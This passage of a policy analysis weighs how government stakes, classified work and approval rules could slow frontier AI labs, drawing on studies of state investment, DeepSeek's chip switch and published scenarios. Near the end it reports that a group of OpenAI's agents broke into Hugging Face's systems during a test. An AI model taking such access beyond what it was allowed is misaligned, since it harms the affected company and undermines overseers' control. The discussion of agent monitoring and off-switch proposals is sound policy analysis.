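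When 312 other investors rated hypothetical fund managers, however, they scored those that already had government investors about 0.65 points higher, the largest effect of any feature. A government stake could therefore put off a company's managers but still help them raise money.

The experiment measured which backers managers wanted, not how their investments performed, and the managers were choosing a backer for a fund rather than a laboratory. An American lab might also worry less about interference than a Chinese fund does, although American banks worked to keep Treasury directors off their boards. Still, the result shows how selection can mislead. If the best companies refuse government money, the government backs weaker ones, and its money will look harmful even if it did no damage.

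### Chinese government funds in AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024), the newest large study of government investment in AI, traced the investments of 1,863 Chinese government funds through as many as four layers of other funds. Between 2000 and 2023, the funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies.

Private funds chose companies that had already produced about three times as much software as those government funds chose. By the end of 2023, output at the government-backed companies had grown by around 500%, faster than at the privately backed ones, but their total output was still lower. Their lower starting point may explain part of the difference in growth. A company that goes from two products to 12 grows by 500%, while one that goes from six to 30 grows by 400% but adds more than twice as many products.

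Among companies founded after 2010 that received both government and private funding, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had picked the company directly instead of investing through another fund, especially if the company had produced little software. They may have taken the government's choice as a sign that the company was promising or that its business suited government policy. They may also have expected political favours.

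Beraja and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and warn that corruption and political capture remain risks. *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty*, a commentary in The Wire China that is more favourable to state investment, acknowledges widespread corruption and waste in the state-backed chip funds that came before China's national AI fund.

The study also defines AI broadly. It identified 1.4 million Chinese AI companies by searching official records for terms such as "big data" and "automation", so most of them have little in common with a lab that trains large models. It counted software products but did not measure their quality.

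### In-Q-Tel's small stakes

The CIA set up In-Q-Tel in 1999 because small technology companies weren't interested in government contracts. Smith (2014), a lawyer who described In-Q-Tel to a National Academies meeting, says it is an independent non-profit modelled on the investment arms of companies such as Intel and Disney. It works for the intelligence agencies under a five-year charter and an annual contract.

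In-Q-Tel invests on light terms. In-Q-Tel (2024) describes itself as a non-controlling investor that invests alongside private venture funds and takes information rights and a board observer seat. It buys shares worth $250,000 to $500,000, or spends up to $3 million on a strategic investment with a work programme, in which it pays the company to adapt its commercial technology to the agencies' needs. This gives the company money and a possible customer, while the agencies get a version they can use without having to run the company.

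In-Q-Tel depends on private investors' judgement as well as their money. Its usual partners included the venture firms Kleiner Perkins and Greylock, which also had people on its board, according to Fortune's *Venture capitalism for spy games* (2013). This makes its effect hard to measure, because if one of its companies does well, the credit may belong to the private investors who chose and advised it. Neither Smith nor In-Q-Tel compares its companies with similar ones that it turned down.

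The small sums also make In-Q-Tel a poor model for a stake in a leading lab. A $3 million project could occupy a 20-person start-up for much of the year and strongly influence what it builds, while a leading lab could give the project to one small team.

### Contracts that come with data

A government customer can give a company data as well as money. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software, which needs huge numbers of pictures of faces. Police forces hire these companies to process video from their street cameras. The companies can then use the video, or the software they trained on it, to build commercial products such as systems for tracking shoppers.

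The sample covered 7,837 companies and government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Companies that won contracts were older and richer than those that didn't, so the researchers compared companies that had all won a contract from a public security agency, but in areas with different numbers of cameras. The first such contract came from an area with more cameras per person than the median in 387 cases, and from an area with fewer in 532.

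Over the next three years, the companies with access to more cameras released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a gain of about 20% over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more government products. Companies in both groups made more commercial software after winning a contract, so the government work did not displace their commercial work.

The evidence that the data caused the gain is fairly good, although better companies might have won the contracts with more data. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held after the researchers allowed for age, funding and earlier output. It also held when they left out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, or from a company's home province, where political connections might matter most.

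The gain may not carry over to today's leading labs. The contracts all came before ChatGPT, and facial-recognition companies needed data that the police held in unusually large amounts. Labs train language models largely on text, code and other material they can get without a government's help. The study also counted products instead of measuring their quality, although releases of more demanding video software also rose.

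Whether a company can reuse what it gets from government work matters even more. Beraja and colleagues note that a company legally barred from reusing the data can still benefit if it is allowed to reuse the models it trained on that data. An AI lab probably couldn't reuse classified data or models trained on it, so the extra work wouldn't improve its public models. Health records or satellite images might be more useful, if privacy rules allowed their reuse.

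Even reusable data has drawbacks. In an earlier version of their paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) warned that demand from surveillance states could distort innovation, take resources from other work and infringe civil liberties. Giving data to a few chosen companies could also discourage new ones from entering the market, which might slow the industry even as the chosen companies sped up.

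### Letting companies choose what to build

The US Air Force gives research awards to small companies through two kinds of competition. In conventional competitions, officials ask for something specific, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In 2018 the Air Force added open competitions, in which companies could propose any technology they thought it might need. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares the two over the period when both were running.

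The study covered 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three officials scored each proposal separately, and the budget determined how many could win. A company just above the cut-off was probably much like one just below it. By comparing companies on either side, the researchers could separate the effect of an award from the Air Force's skill at choosing promising companies.

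| Later result, up to early 2023 | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contract outside the award programme | Up 11 percentage points | No clear effect |
| Venture capital investment | Up 12 points | No clear effect |
| A patent | Up 9 points | No gain, and possibly a fall |
| More awards from the same type of programme | No clear effect | Probably more likely |

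The open awards did better with less money, paying about $50,000 for three months' work, compared with about $150,000 for nine months under the conventional awards. Howell and colleagues think open competitions let companies show officials military uses for their technology that the officials hadn't known about. A company could keep developing a product it already planned to sell to private customers, and use the award to show investors that a large buyer was interested.

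Open competitions also attracted younger companies and more companies from places such as Silicon Valley, so differences between the companies might explain the gains. To test this, the researchers looked at 507 companies that had applied to conventional competitions before trying an open one. Winning the open award raised their chance of a later defence contract by about 15 percentage points. Among conventional competitions, those with looser topics led to more and better patents. Both results suggest that freedom to choose the project contributed to the gains, separately from the type of company.

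The estimates are uncertain, with a wide range around the effect on defence contracts. About half of the companies had five employees or fewer, so a small award could change their plans in a way it couldn't change OpenAI's. None of the projects was classified, so it is unclear whether the same freedom would help a cleared lab doing secret work, which could hardly propose solutions to problems it wasn't allowed to know about.

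*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, a Microeconomic Insights summary by the same researchers, compares the patents of large defence contractors, which have filled government orders for decades, with those of similar companies outside defence. It gives more weight to patents that later inventors cited. On this measure, the contractors were about 15% ahead in 1976 and between 15% and 40% behind by 2019. The decline can't be blamed on government orders alone, because the contractors also bought many of their competitors in those years, and patents miss inventions that a company keeps secret.

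### Which terms go with which result

The Air Force study has the strongest evidence of cause and effect, followed by the facial-recognition study. The studies of investors depend more on comparisons between companies that differed from the start.

| Term of the deal | What happened to the companies studied | What it might mean for a leading lab |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate government share beside private investors | More funding, and more sales and stock market listings | Little gain unless the government brings something the lab lacks |
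| Most of the money from the government | Fewer sales and listings | A reason to be wary of heavy dependence on the state |
| Data that the company can reuse | More commercial products | A gain from some public data, but not from classified data |
| Freedom to propose the product | More defence contracts, private investment and patents | Less disruption if the government buys the lab's ordinary model |
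| A product that officials specify | No gain beyond repeat awards | Staff may spend time on tools that no other customer wants |

The 5% government stake that OpenAI suggested would not by itself bring any of the benefits in the table, because the government would supply no money, data or orders. Senator Sanders's plan would give the government half of each company, also without paying. The venture capital studies are a poor guide to that plan because they cover companies that received money for their shares. The Chinese experiment is a better guide, since it suggests that managers would worry most about interference in their decisions.

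None of these studies tested the separate effects of a board observer, a reporting duty or a consent right. In-Q-Tel combines board observers and reporting duties with work programmes and private investment, and the Chinese managers objected to interference in general rather than to a particular contract clause. The poor results of companies with mostly public money could come from the size of the government's stake or from its control, which is harder to measure.

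An AI lab negotiating with a government could still use the findings. Selling its existing model would probably slow it less than building one to an official's specification, and access to power might be worth more to it than cash. If the government insisted on a special version, the lab could limit the slowdown by keeping the right to reuse the work in its other products.

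## What has state influence done to the pace of Chinese AI labs?

The Chinese government has small stakes in some of the country's AI companies and can put pressure on all of them. Its clearest reported effect on a lab's speed came in 2025, when DeepSeek, the company behind the R1 model, delayed its next model after officials encouraged it to use Chinese chips. But American export controls were also limiting DeepSeek's supply of better chips, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay each government caused.

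### ByteDance's 1% shareholder

China's version of a golden share is the special management share. A state body buys about 1% of a company or one of its subsidiaries and can usually appoint a director. In April 2021 a state-owned company took such a stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, the main Chinese subsidiary of TikTok's owner. The buyer was owned by the national broadcaster, the Beijing city government's investment arm and a fund under China's internet regulator, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021). The buyer could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors and chose Wu Shugang, a government official, the South China Morning Post reported.

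The state paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That was 1% of the subsidiary's registered capital and far too little to help ByteDance build anything, so any effect on the company's speed would have to come through the director.

The state's director sits on the board of a ByteDance subsidiary, not the parent company's board. Yang and Goh (2021) reported that the subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao. Fortune (2023) described a company chart that links the subsidiary to ByteDance's parent company through contracts. With one vote in three, the state's director can't normally decide anything alone, but the other two directors know that a regulator is behind any question the director raises about what the apps show their users.

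Sayari, a company that sells data on corporate ownership, describes these shares as much more powerful, with rights that include vetoes over strategy and the authority to approve content. ByteDance hasn't published its agreement, so outsiders can't check whether the state has a veto there. It also isn't known whether the subsidiary's board discusses AI models.

The arrangement probably wasn't designed for AI research. According to NDTV, the social network Weibo told American regulators that a similar state company had gained the right to one of three board seats at a Weibo subsidiary in 2020. ByteDance launched its chatbot, Doubao, in 2023, two years after the state took its stake, so there is no earlier period to compare the pace of its AI work against.

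### State funds in the labs

State investors have since funded companies that mainly build models. Reuters reported that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, raised about 1.8 billion yuan in March 2025 in three deals backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

DeepSeek had taken no outside venture capital before 2026 (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Its money came from a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also set up. In June 2026 it raised about 50 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion). A state chip fund had been expected to lead the round, but Liang himself put in the most, about 20 billion yuan (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*).

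The National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state fund, invested 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek on better terms than the other outside investors got. 陈 (2026), in *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊*, takes the details from The Information, which relied on anonymous sources. The other investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang managed. They couldn't sell for five years, and they got financial reports but no votes. The state fund bought its shares directly, got votes and could sell at any time.

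Those votes give the fund little power, because its stake is about 0.28%, according to company records from July cited in 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). No report mentions a state director or a consent right.

DeepSeek's second funding round brought in more state money. Its investors appeared in company records in November, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that they included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. The partnership set up for that round holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and an arm of the state-backed broker Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's money. Each therefore indirectly owns about 1.3% of DeepSeek. China Telecom, also state-owned,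 has a smaller indirect stake. DeepSeek hasn't published the terms.

In the field experiment, private Chinese fund managers were wary of state investors, but DeepSeek could choose among eager backers and still accepted several state investors. These stakes are too recent to have affected its models much.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's after the company released its R1 model that January. The newspaper's unnamed sources said DeepSeek had persistent technical problems training its next model, R2, on the Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and missed a launch planned for May.

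DeepSeek had no outside shareholders at the time, so the pressure can't have come through a state stake. The same report also attributed the delay to slow preparation of the training data. The Information had reported in June that Liang was unhappy with R2's performance, a problem that could have delayed the model on any chip.

DeepSeek never announced a date for R2, so outsiders can't measure the delay. Meanwhile, it released V3.1 in August 2025, V3.2 in December and a preview of V4 in April 2026, 15 months after R1.

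Changing chips is harder for training than for inference (running a finished model to answer users). A large training run links thousands of chips for weeks, and a fault in a few of them can stop the whole run. In inference, separate groups of chips answer separate requests, so a fault affects only some users. Engineers switching to a new type of chip also have to rewrite the low-level programs that run calculations on it.

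Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that Huawei's chips had been used to refine a DeepSeek model by June 2026, although Chinese chips still had difficulty with training in general. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027.

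DeepSeek has confirmed that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported in December. Over two hours, the typical request began to receive an answer after 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at about 138 tokens (word fragments) a second. Those speeds are good for requests averaging 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of that text. The figures cover inference only, and the software also runs on Nvidia chips.

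| Point about DeepSeek | Basis |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips carry substantial live traffic | Confirmed by the company, December 2026 |
| A state AI fund holds about 0.28% | Company records, July 2026 |
| The fund has votes and can sell at any time | Unnamed sources, The Information, June 2026 |
| Officials encouraged the use of Huawei chips, and training problems delayed R2 | Unnamed sources, Financial Times, August 2025 |
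| Some staff need permission to travel abroad | Unnamed sources, Bloomberg, May 2026 |

A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026) that work with Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of its priorities for 2026. This doesn't show how much officials influenced the choice, because DeepSeek has its own reason to make Huawei's chips work: it can't buy all the Nvidia chips it wants.

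The switch could even speed DeepSeek up in the long run. Suppose it stopped all progress for six months, then gave the lab enough extra chips to work 50% faster. The lab would make up the lost time within 18 months of the start of the switch, and would be ahead from then on. If the new chips only replaced ones the lab could have bought anyway, it would never make up the lost time.

### Limits on staff and models

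Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to travel abroad. New national rules took effect on 15 September. According to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), they let officials stop a person from leaving China if that person is suspected of breaking Chinese rules on exports or trade in technology and the breach could put the country's industries or technology at risk.

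Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026) pointed out in *怕都跑去美國？* that this wasn't a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether the rule covered every restricted employee's family. The travel reports rely on unnamed sources, but the September rules are public.

China's travel limits don't stop researchers from using their lab's models or talking to colleagues, whereas the American order to Anthropic did stop its foreign staff from doing so. The limits may even help Chinese labs in the short run by making it harder for foreign companies to hire their best people, but they could hurt the labs later. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій.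 Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). If enough of them left before they became important enough to restrict, the labs would lose future leaders. There are no public figures on how many have left this early.

In July 2026, officials also talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Such limits would affect sales and release plans first. They could later slow development if the labs lost foreign revenue or the help of outside programmers who improve openly released models.

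### The shortage of computing power

Chinese labs are still some months behind the leading American ones, and a shortage of chips could explain much of that gap without any interference from Beijing. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

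If both sites devoted all their capacity to the same training run and used it equally well, the Chinese site would take about 14 times as long. The gap between labs is smaller, because a lab can use several sites and find methods that need less computing power. But a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, which slows the search for such methods.

Shan and Patel also see computing power as what DeepSeek lacks. The state helped the Chinese facial-recognition companies with data, but it could help DeepSeek more with computing power. It can build data centres and direct state-owned companies to buy computing services, so its support may have offset some of the time lost to its demands.

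The two explanations also overlap. US export controls made Nvidia's chips scarce, which gave Chinese officials a stronger reason to promote Huawei's, so DeepSeek might have faced less pressure to switch if the controls hadn't existed. With no pressure from officials, it might have trained R2 on Nvidia chips from the start, but on fewer of them than it wanted. There isn't enough public information about DeepSeek's chips to separate the two effects.

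### Why Beijing hasn't taken the labs over

The Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers steering its labs to taking them over, because a takeover could damage them. A nationalised lab might lose its best researchers, improve its models more slowly and spend its time answering to officials. It could then fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The article cites Chinese policy documents that promise better pay, freer movement of staff between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms.

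This is a reasonable account of Beijing's motives, but it is not evidence that state control would slow a lab. The same article offers a simpler reason for restraint. Beijing can already influence labs through licences, data rules, purchasing and access to computing power. The travel limits also suggest that officials will sometimes risk annoying the researchers they are said to want to keep.

DeepSeek's early success gives the argument some support. 陈 reports that many people in China's AI industry credited R1 partly to the lab's lack of outside investors, which meant it didn't have to hurry to make money. However, this counts against impatient investors in general, and a state fund might be more patient than a private one.

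### How far the Chinese cases apply to a Western lab

We can't estimate from the Chinese record how much a government stake would slow an American or European lab. The known stakes are tiny, nobody has compared similar labs with and without them, and Beijing can press a company whether or not it owns shares. American labs can also openly defy officials at much less risk than Chinese labs. Anthropic, for example, sued the US government over its Pentagon ban.

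DeepSeek's experience is useful mainly as a warning about one kind of condition, a demand to change chips. Such a demand interferes directly with development, while ByteDance's state director may never have voted on an AI model. The US government owns part of Intel and wants more American chipmaking, so it could make a similar demand, although there is no report that it has asked a lab to train on Intel's chips. If it did, the lab could offer to use them for inference first and keep training on chips its engineers already know.

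## How much slower could a frontier lab become, and would that be a loss?

A demand to change chips could affect nearly everything a lab does, while a team of 50 people with security clearances might affect very little. Nobody has measured how much either would slow a leading lab, but we can use simple arithmetic to show how the loss depends on how much work a condition covers and how much it slows that work. The inputs in the examples below are illustrations, not estimates.

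### A formula for a lab's speed

Suppose a lab needs 100 days of work to improve its model by a certain amount. If restrictions slow 20 days of that work to 60% of its former speed, those 20 days become about 33, the whole job takes 113 days, and the lab's overall speed falls by about 12%. If the same restrictions cover 80 days of the work, the job takes 153 days and overall speed falls by about 35%.

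If a share f of the work falls under restrictions and runs at relative speed r, the lab's overall speed is 1/((1 − f) + f/r). This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The table shows how much speed the lab loses for different values of f and r.

| Share of work restricted | Restricted work at 90% speed | At 60% speed | At 30% speed |
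|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 2% | 12% | 32% |
| 50% | 5% | 25% | 54% |
| 80% | 8% | 35% | 65% |

A mild rule that covers most of the lab can slow it less than a harsh rule that covers one team. Slowing 80% of the work to 90% of its normal speed slows the whole lab by about 8%, while slowing 5% of the work to 30% of normal speed slows it by about 10%.

A government might also help the lab get more computing power. If the extra chips raised output by 15%, a lab with a fifth of its work under restrictions would be about 1% faster than when it started. A lab with four-fifths of its work under restrictions would still be 25% slower, and would need a 53% increase in output from the chips to break even.

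In the formula, restricted and unrestricted work happen one after the other, so a delay in either delays the whole job. Labs do many things in parallel, which can make the loss smaller or larger. If separate teams produce separate improvements, and the lab can use each one as soon as it is ready, the overall speed is (1 − f) + fr. The losses in the two main examples then fall from 12% to 8% and from 35% to 32%.

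If a model needs both restricted and unrestricted work, and the two happen at the same time, the model is finished when the longer one is done. Suppose each used to take 100 days. At 60% speed the restricted work takes 167 days, and the lab is 40% slower however few people do that work. But if the restricted work used to take only 50 days, it now takes 83, and the model is still ready on day 100.

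### Three packages of terms

A passive government stake like the one in Intel doesn't restrict any work, so it wouldn't slow a lab down. A second arrangement might combine a government director with a separate unit for classified work. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers moves 50 of them to the unit, and nothing they do there improves its public models. Of the work outside the unit, 5% depends on it and runs at 60% of normal speed. The director's objections delay the whole lab by one week a year, which is probably too pessimistic, since the other directors can outvote one member. Together these make the lab about 10% slower. If it hired 50 new people for the unit instead, the loss would be about 5%.

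In the third package, the government classifies the lab's core research. If that covers 80% of the lab's work and slows that work to 60% of its normal speed, the lab as a whole is 35% slower. The next table also shows the effect of changing one term of the second package at a time.

| Terms | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Passive stake | None |
| Director and separate cleared unit | 10% |
| Observer and separate cleared unit | 8% |
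| Director, with classified work spread through the ordinary teams | 22% |
| Director, separate unit, and a yearly approval that takes officials 60 days | 17% |
| Director, separate unit, and a yearly approval with a 14-day limit | 12% |
| Core research classified | 35% |

Keeping the classified work separate makes the largest difference. If the lab spread it across its ordinary teams and 30% of their work became restricted, the loss would more than double. The two rows with an approval assume that officials must approve one large training run a year, not the release of a finished model, and that half the lab's work waits for their answer. A deadline for that answer reduces the loss by about five percentage points. Replacing the director with an observer reduces it by only two, entirely because of the assumed week of delay.

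None of these changes would help much if the government classified the core research. The lab would gain more by narrowing the definition of "core". If the government classified only a quarter of that work, the loss would fall from 35% to 12%. The formula also leaves out the transition to classified work. Top Secret clearances take 243 days on average, and most of the lab's researchers would be unable to work on their own projects until they were cleared.

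### When AI does much of the research

These examples assume that people do the research, which is less true every month. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the model did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. The figures are rough because they come from Claude's ratings of about 15,000 tasks in Anthropic's internal records.

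METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding Anthropic up. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

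A software agent has no nationality, so a citizenship rule doesn't exclude it from classified work. Suppose the government classifies 80% of a lab's work, and agents can do 26% of that work at full speed. The lab's loss would then fall from 35% to 28%. If agents could do 90% of the classified work at full speed, the loss would be 5%.

This works only if the agents are as useful inside the restricted network as outside it. They need approved computers, permission to read each compartment's files and a current model. If officials took as long to approve a new model as they now take to approve a contractor's computer system, the wait would be 64 days. If the lab released a model every 49 days, its researchers on classified work would always be at least one model behind.

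A ban on agents would be much worse, and the loss would grow as agents improve. If AI doubles the speed of research everywhere else, people working without it at 60% of the old speed would be at only 30% of the new speed. With 80% of its work restricted, the lab would lose 65% of its speed instead of 35%.

Agents in separate compartments couldn't share their findings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents shared findings while studying how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, and nobody tested how the agents would have done without sharing.

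Officials couldn't approve agents' actions one at a time. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and its monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them, IT之家 reported. That is roughly 21,000 blocked actions, so officials who had to rule on each one would face nearly 700 cases a day. A government that wanted to control what agents did would have to approve the monitoring software and let it make nearly all the individual decisions.

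The people who supervise the agents would still need clearances. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. If 35% of a lab's reviewers were ineligible for clearances and the lab couldn't replace them, the classified work would run at 65% of its normal speed, however many agents the lab had.

Limits on discussion may also matter more as coding gets faster. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Suppose coding used to take half of all research time and is now eight times faster. Research would be only 1.8 times faster overall, and other work would take up 89% of the time it now requires. Much of that work is choosing experiments and interpreting results, which researchers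 do partly by talking to each other.

That calculation may be too pessimistic about AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, notes that if the other work were a strict bottleneck, it would limit even the amount of code staff could produce, however fast they coded. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that the bottleneck is less strict, or that staff now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic gives examples of such code, including fixes for old bugs that nobody had found time to fix.

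### What published scenarios assume

Several writers have imagined a government taking much more control of AI research, and they disagree about how this would affect its speed. In his 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner wanted all research staff to work in secure rooms, with clearances, constant monitoring and more than one person's approval to run any code. Yet he used a slowdown of only 10% as an illustration. If such rules covered all of a lab's research, the work would have to run at 90% of its normal speed to keep the loss that low. If work under the rules ran at 60% of normal speed, they could cover only a sixth of the lab's research.

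Aschenbrenner also argued that labs should tighten security gradually, because a government that panicked later would impose the same rules all at once and slow the labs far more. The waiting times for clearances and secure buildings support his argument, since a lab that started early could keep working while it waited.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American lab called OpenBrain. In May 2027, a defence contract requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most do, but the lab sidelines or fires some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety concerns. The story calls this loss "only somewhat costly" because AI already does most of the research. A month later in the story, removing every human researcher would slow the work by 50%. If the slowdown were proportional,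 dismissing a tenth of them would slow it by about 5%.

Clearances would have to arrive about four times as fast as Top Secret ones do now. The assumption about automation looks stronger than it did when the scenario appeared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers METR's findings several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. But a lab might lose some of the few staff whose judgement the agents couldn't yet replace, so a proportional estimate of the loss may be too low.

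Government control also brings OpenBrain advantages. Officials draw up a plan to seize its American rivals' data centres, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In the story, chips limit progress more than staff do. An automated workforce equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast, only quadruples the rate at which the lab finds better methods. A government that removed some of a lab's staff but gave it more chips could therefore speed it up, at the expense of other labs.

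In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes a government has already combined the leading labs' work into one project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. She takes no position on whether a government should do this, but proposes ways to slow or stop the project. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, though longer stops would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt. A board of technical experts would have to approve each model by a supermajority before training, after the first stage of training, before the project used the model internally, and whenever the model was given new powers.

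Suppose a model takes 180 days to build, each of the four votes takes a week, and all work on the model stops meanwhile. The project would take 208 days, making it 13% slower. That is close to the loss from restricting a fifth of a lab's work, but here the time goes into checking whether the model is safe. A failed vote would have a much larger effect, because the board could refuse to let the work continue until the staff had made a convincing case for the model's safety. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that pauses are likely because nobody yet knows how to make such a case for very advanced models.

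Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes a milder proposal that keeps the labs private. Governments would review only training runs above a set amount of computing power, at first requiring notice and risk assessments and later perhaps approval in advance. He expected the burden to be small, partly because each company would do such a run only once or twice a year. Leading labs now release models far more often. Not every release needs a new run of that size, but a lab that had to ask permission more often would lose more time.

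### Is a slower lab a loss?

A lab that is 12% slower loses about six weeks of progress a year, and one that is 35% slower loses about 18. Senator Sanders might not regret either loss. When he introduced his bill, he said of AI that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). He argues that AI threatens jobs, privacy and mental health, and that a few billionaires should not decide how fast it arrives. People harmed by a technology currently have little say over its pace, and they have a good claim to more.

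However, his fund would make the choice harder. His office suggests that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, and that the payments could grow with the companies. If the commission voted to slow the labs, it would also be cutting the payments, which might make it reluctant to act.

Those who want to go faster worry most about China. Suppose an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both move at the same pace. If restrictions make the American lab 12% slower, its lead lasts a little over four years, and if they make it 35% slower, 17 months. Better security would extend both periods if it stopped the Chinese lab from copying American methods. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead also matters for safety, because a country a year or two ahead can stop and fix a dangerous model, while one only a month or two ahead may not dare to.

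That argument supports keeping a lead but not moving at maximum speed at every moment, because a lead gives a country time for safety work only if the country is willing to use some of that time.

Many people inside the labs now want a way to slow down together. Dario Amodei argued for this in a September 2026 essay, according to a post on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to build the next generation of AI and that a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In a separate statement, 1,386 employees of leading labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, which is a smaller request than an immediate halt.

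Barnett and Scher go further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of the present course of AI development. They want governments to build an "off switch", the laws and technical controls needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it for a halt that might last decades. They rate loss of control as highly likely both if a US government project races ahead and if private companies develop AI under light regulation. They accept that a halt would be hard to achieve and would delay AI's benefits. Someone who shares their view would consider a lab hardly any safer for heading towards the same result 12% more slowly.

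Slowing one lab does little to slow the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to agree. If the US government took a stake in OpenAI alone and slowed it by a third, customers and researchers could move to its rivals. The Sanders bill would avoid that problem among the large American labs, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones.

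How a lab loses time also matters. Compartments and clearance queues slow safety research along with everything else every day, whether or not the lab is building anything dangerous. A pause at a set threshold causes no delay until a model reaches that threshold, and then gives staff time to deal with a particular danger. Someone who wants AI to advance more slowly for safety's sake should therefore prefer a power to pause over rules that slow all research, though someone who mainly fears theft might reasonably prefer the rules.

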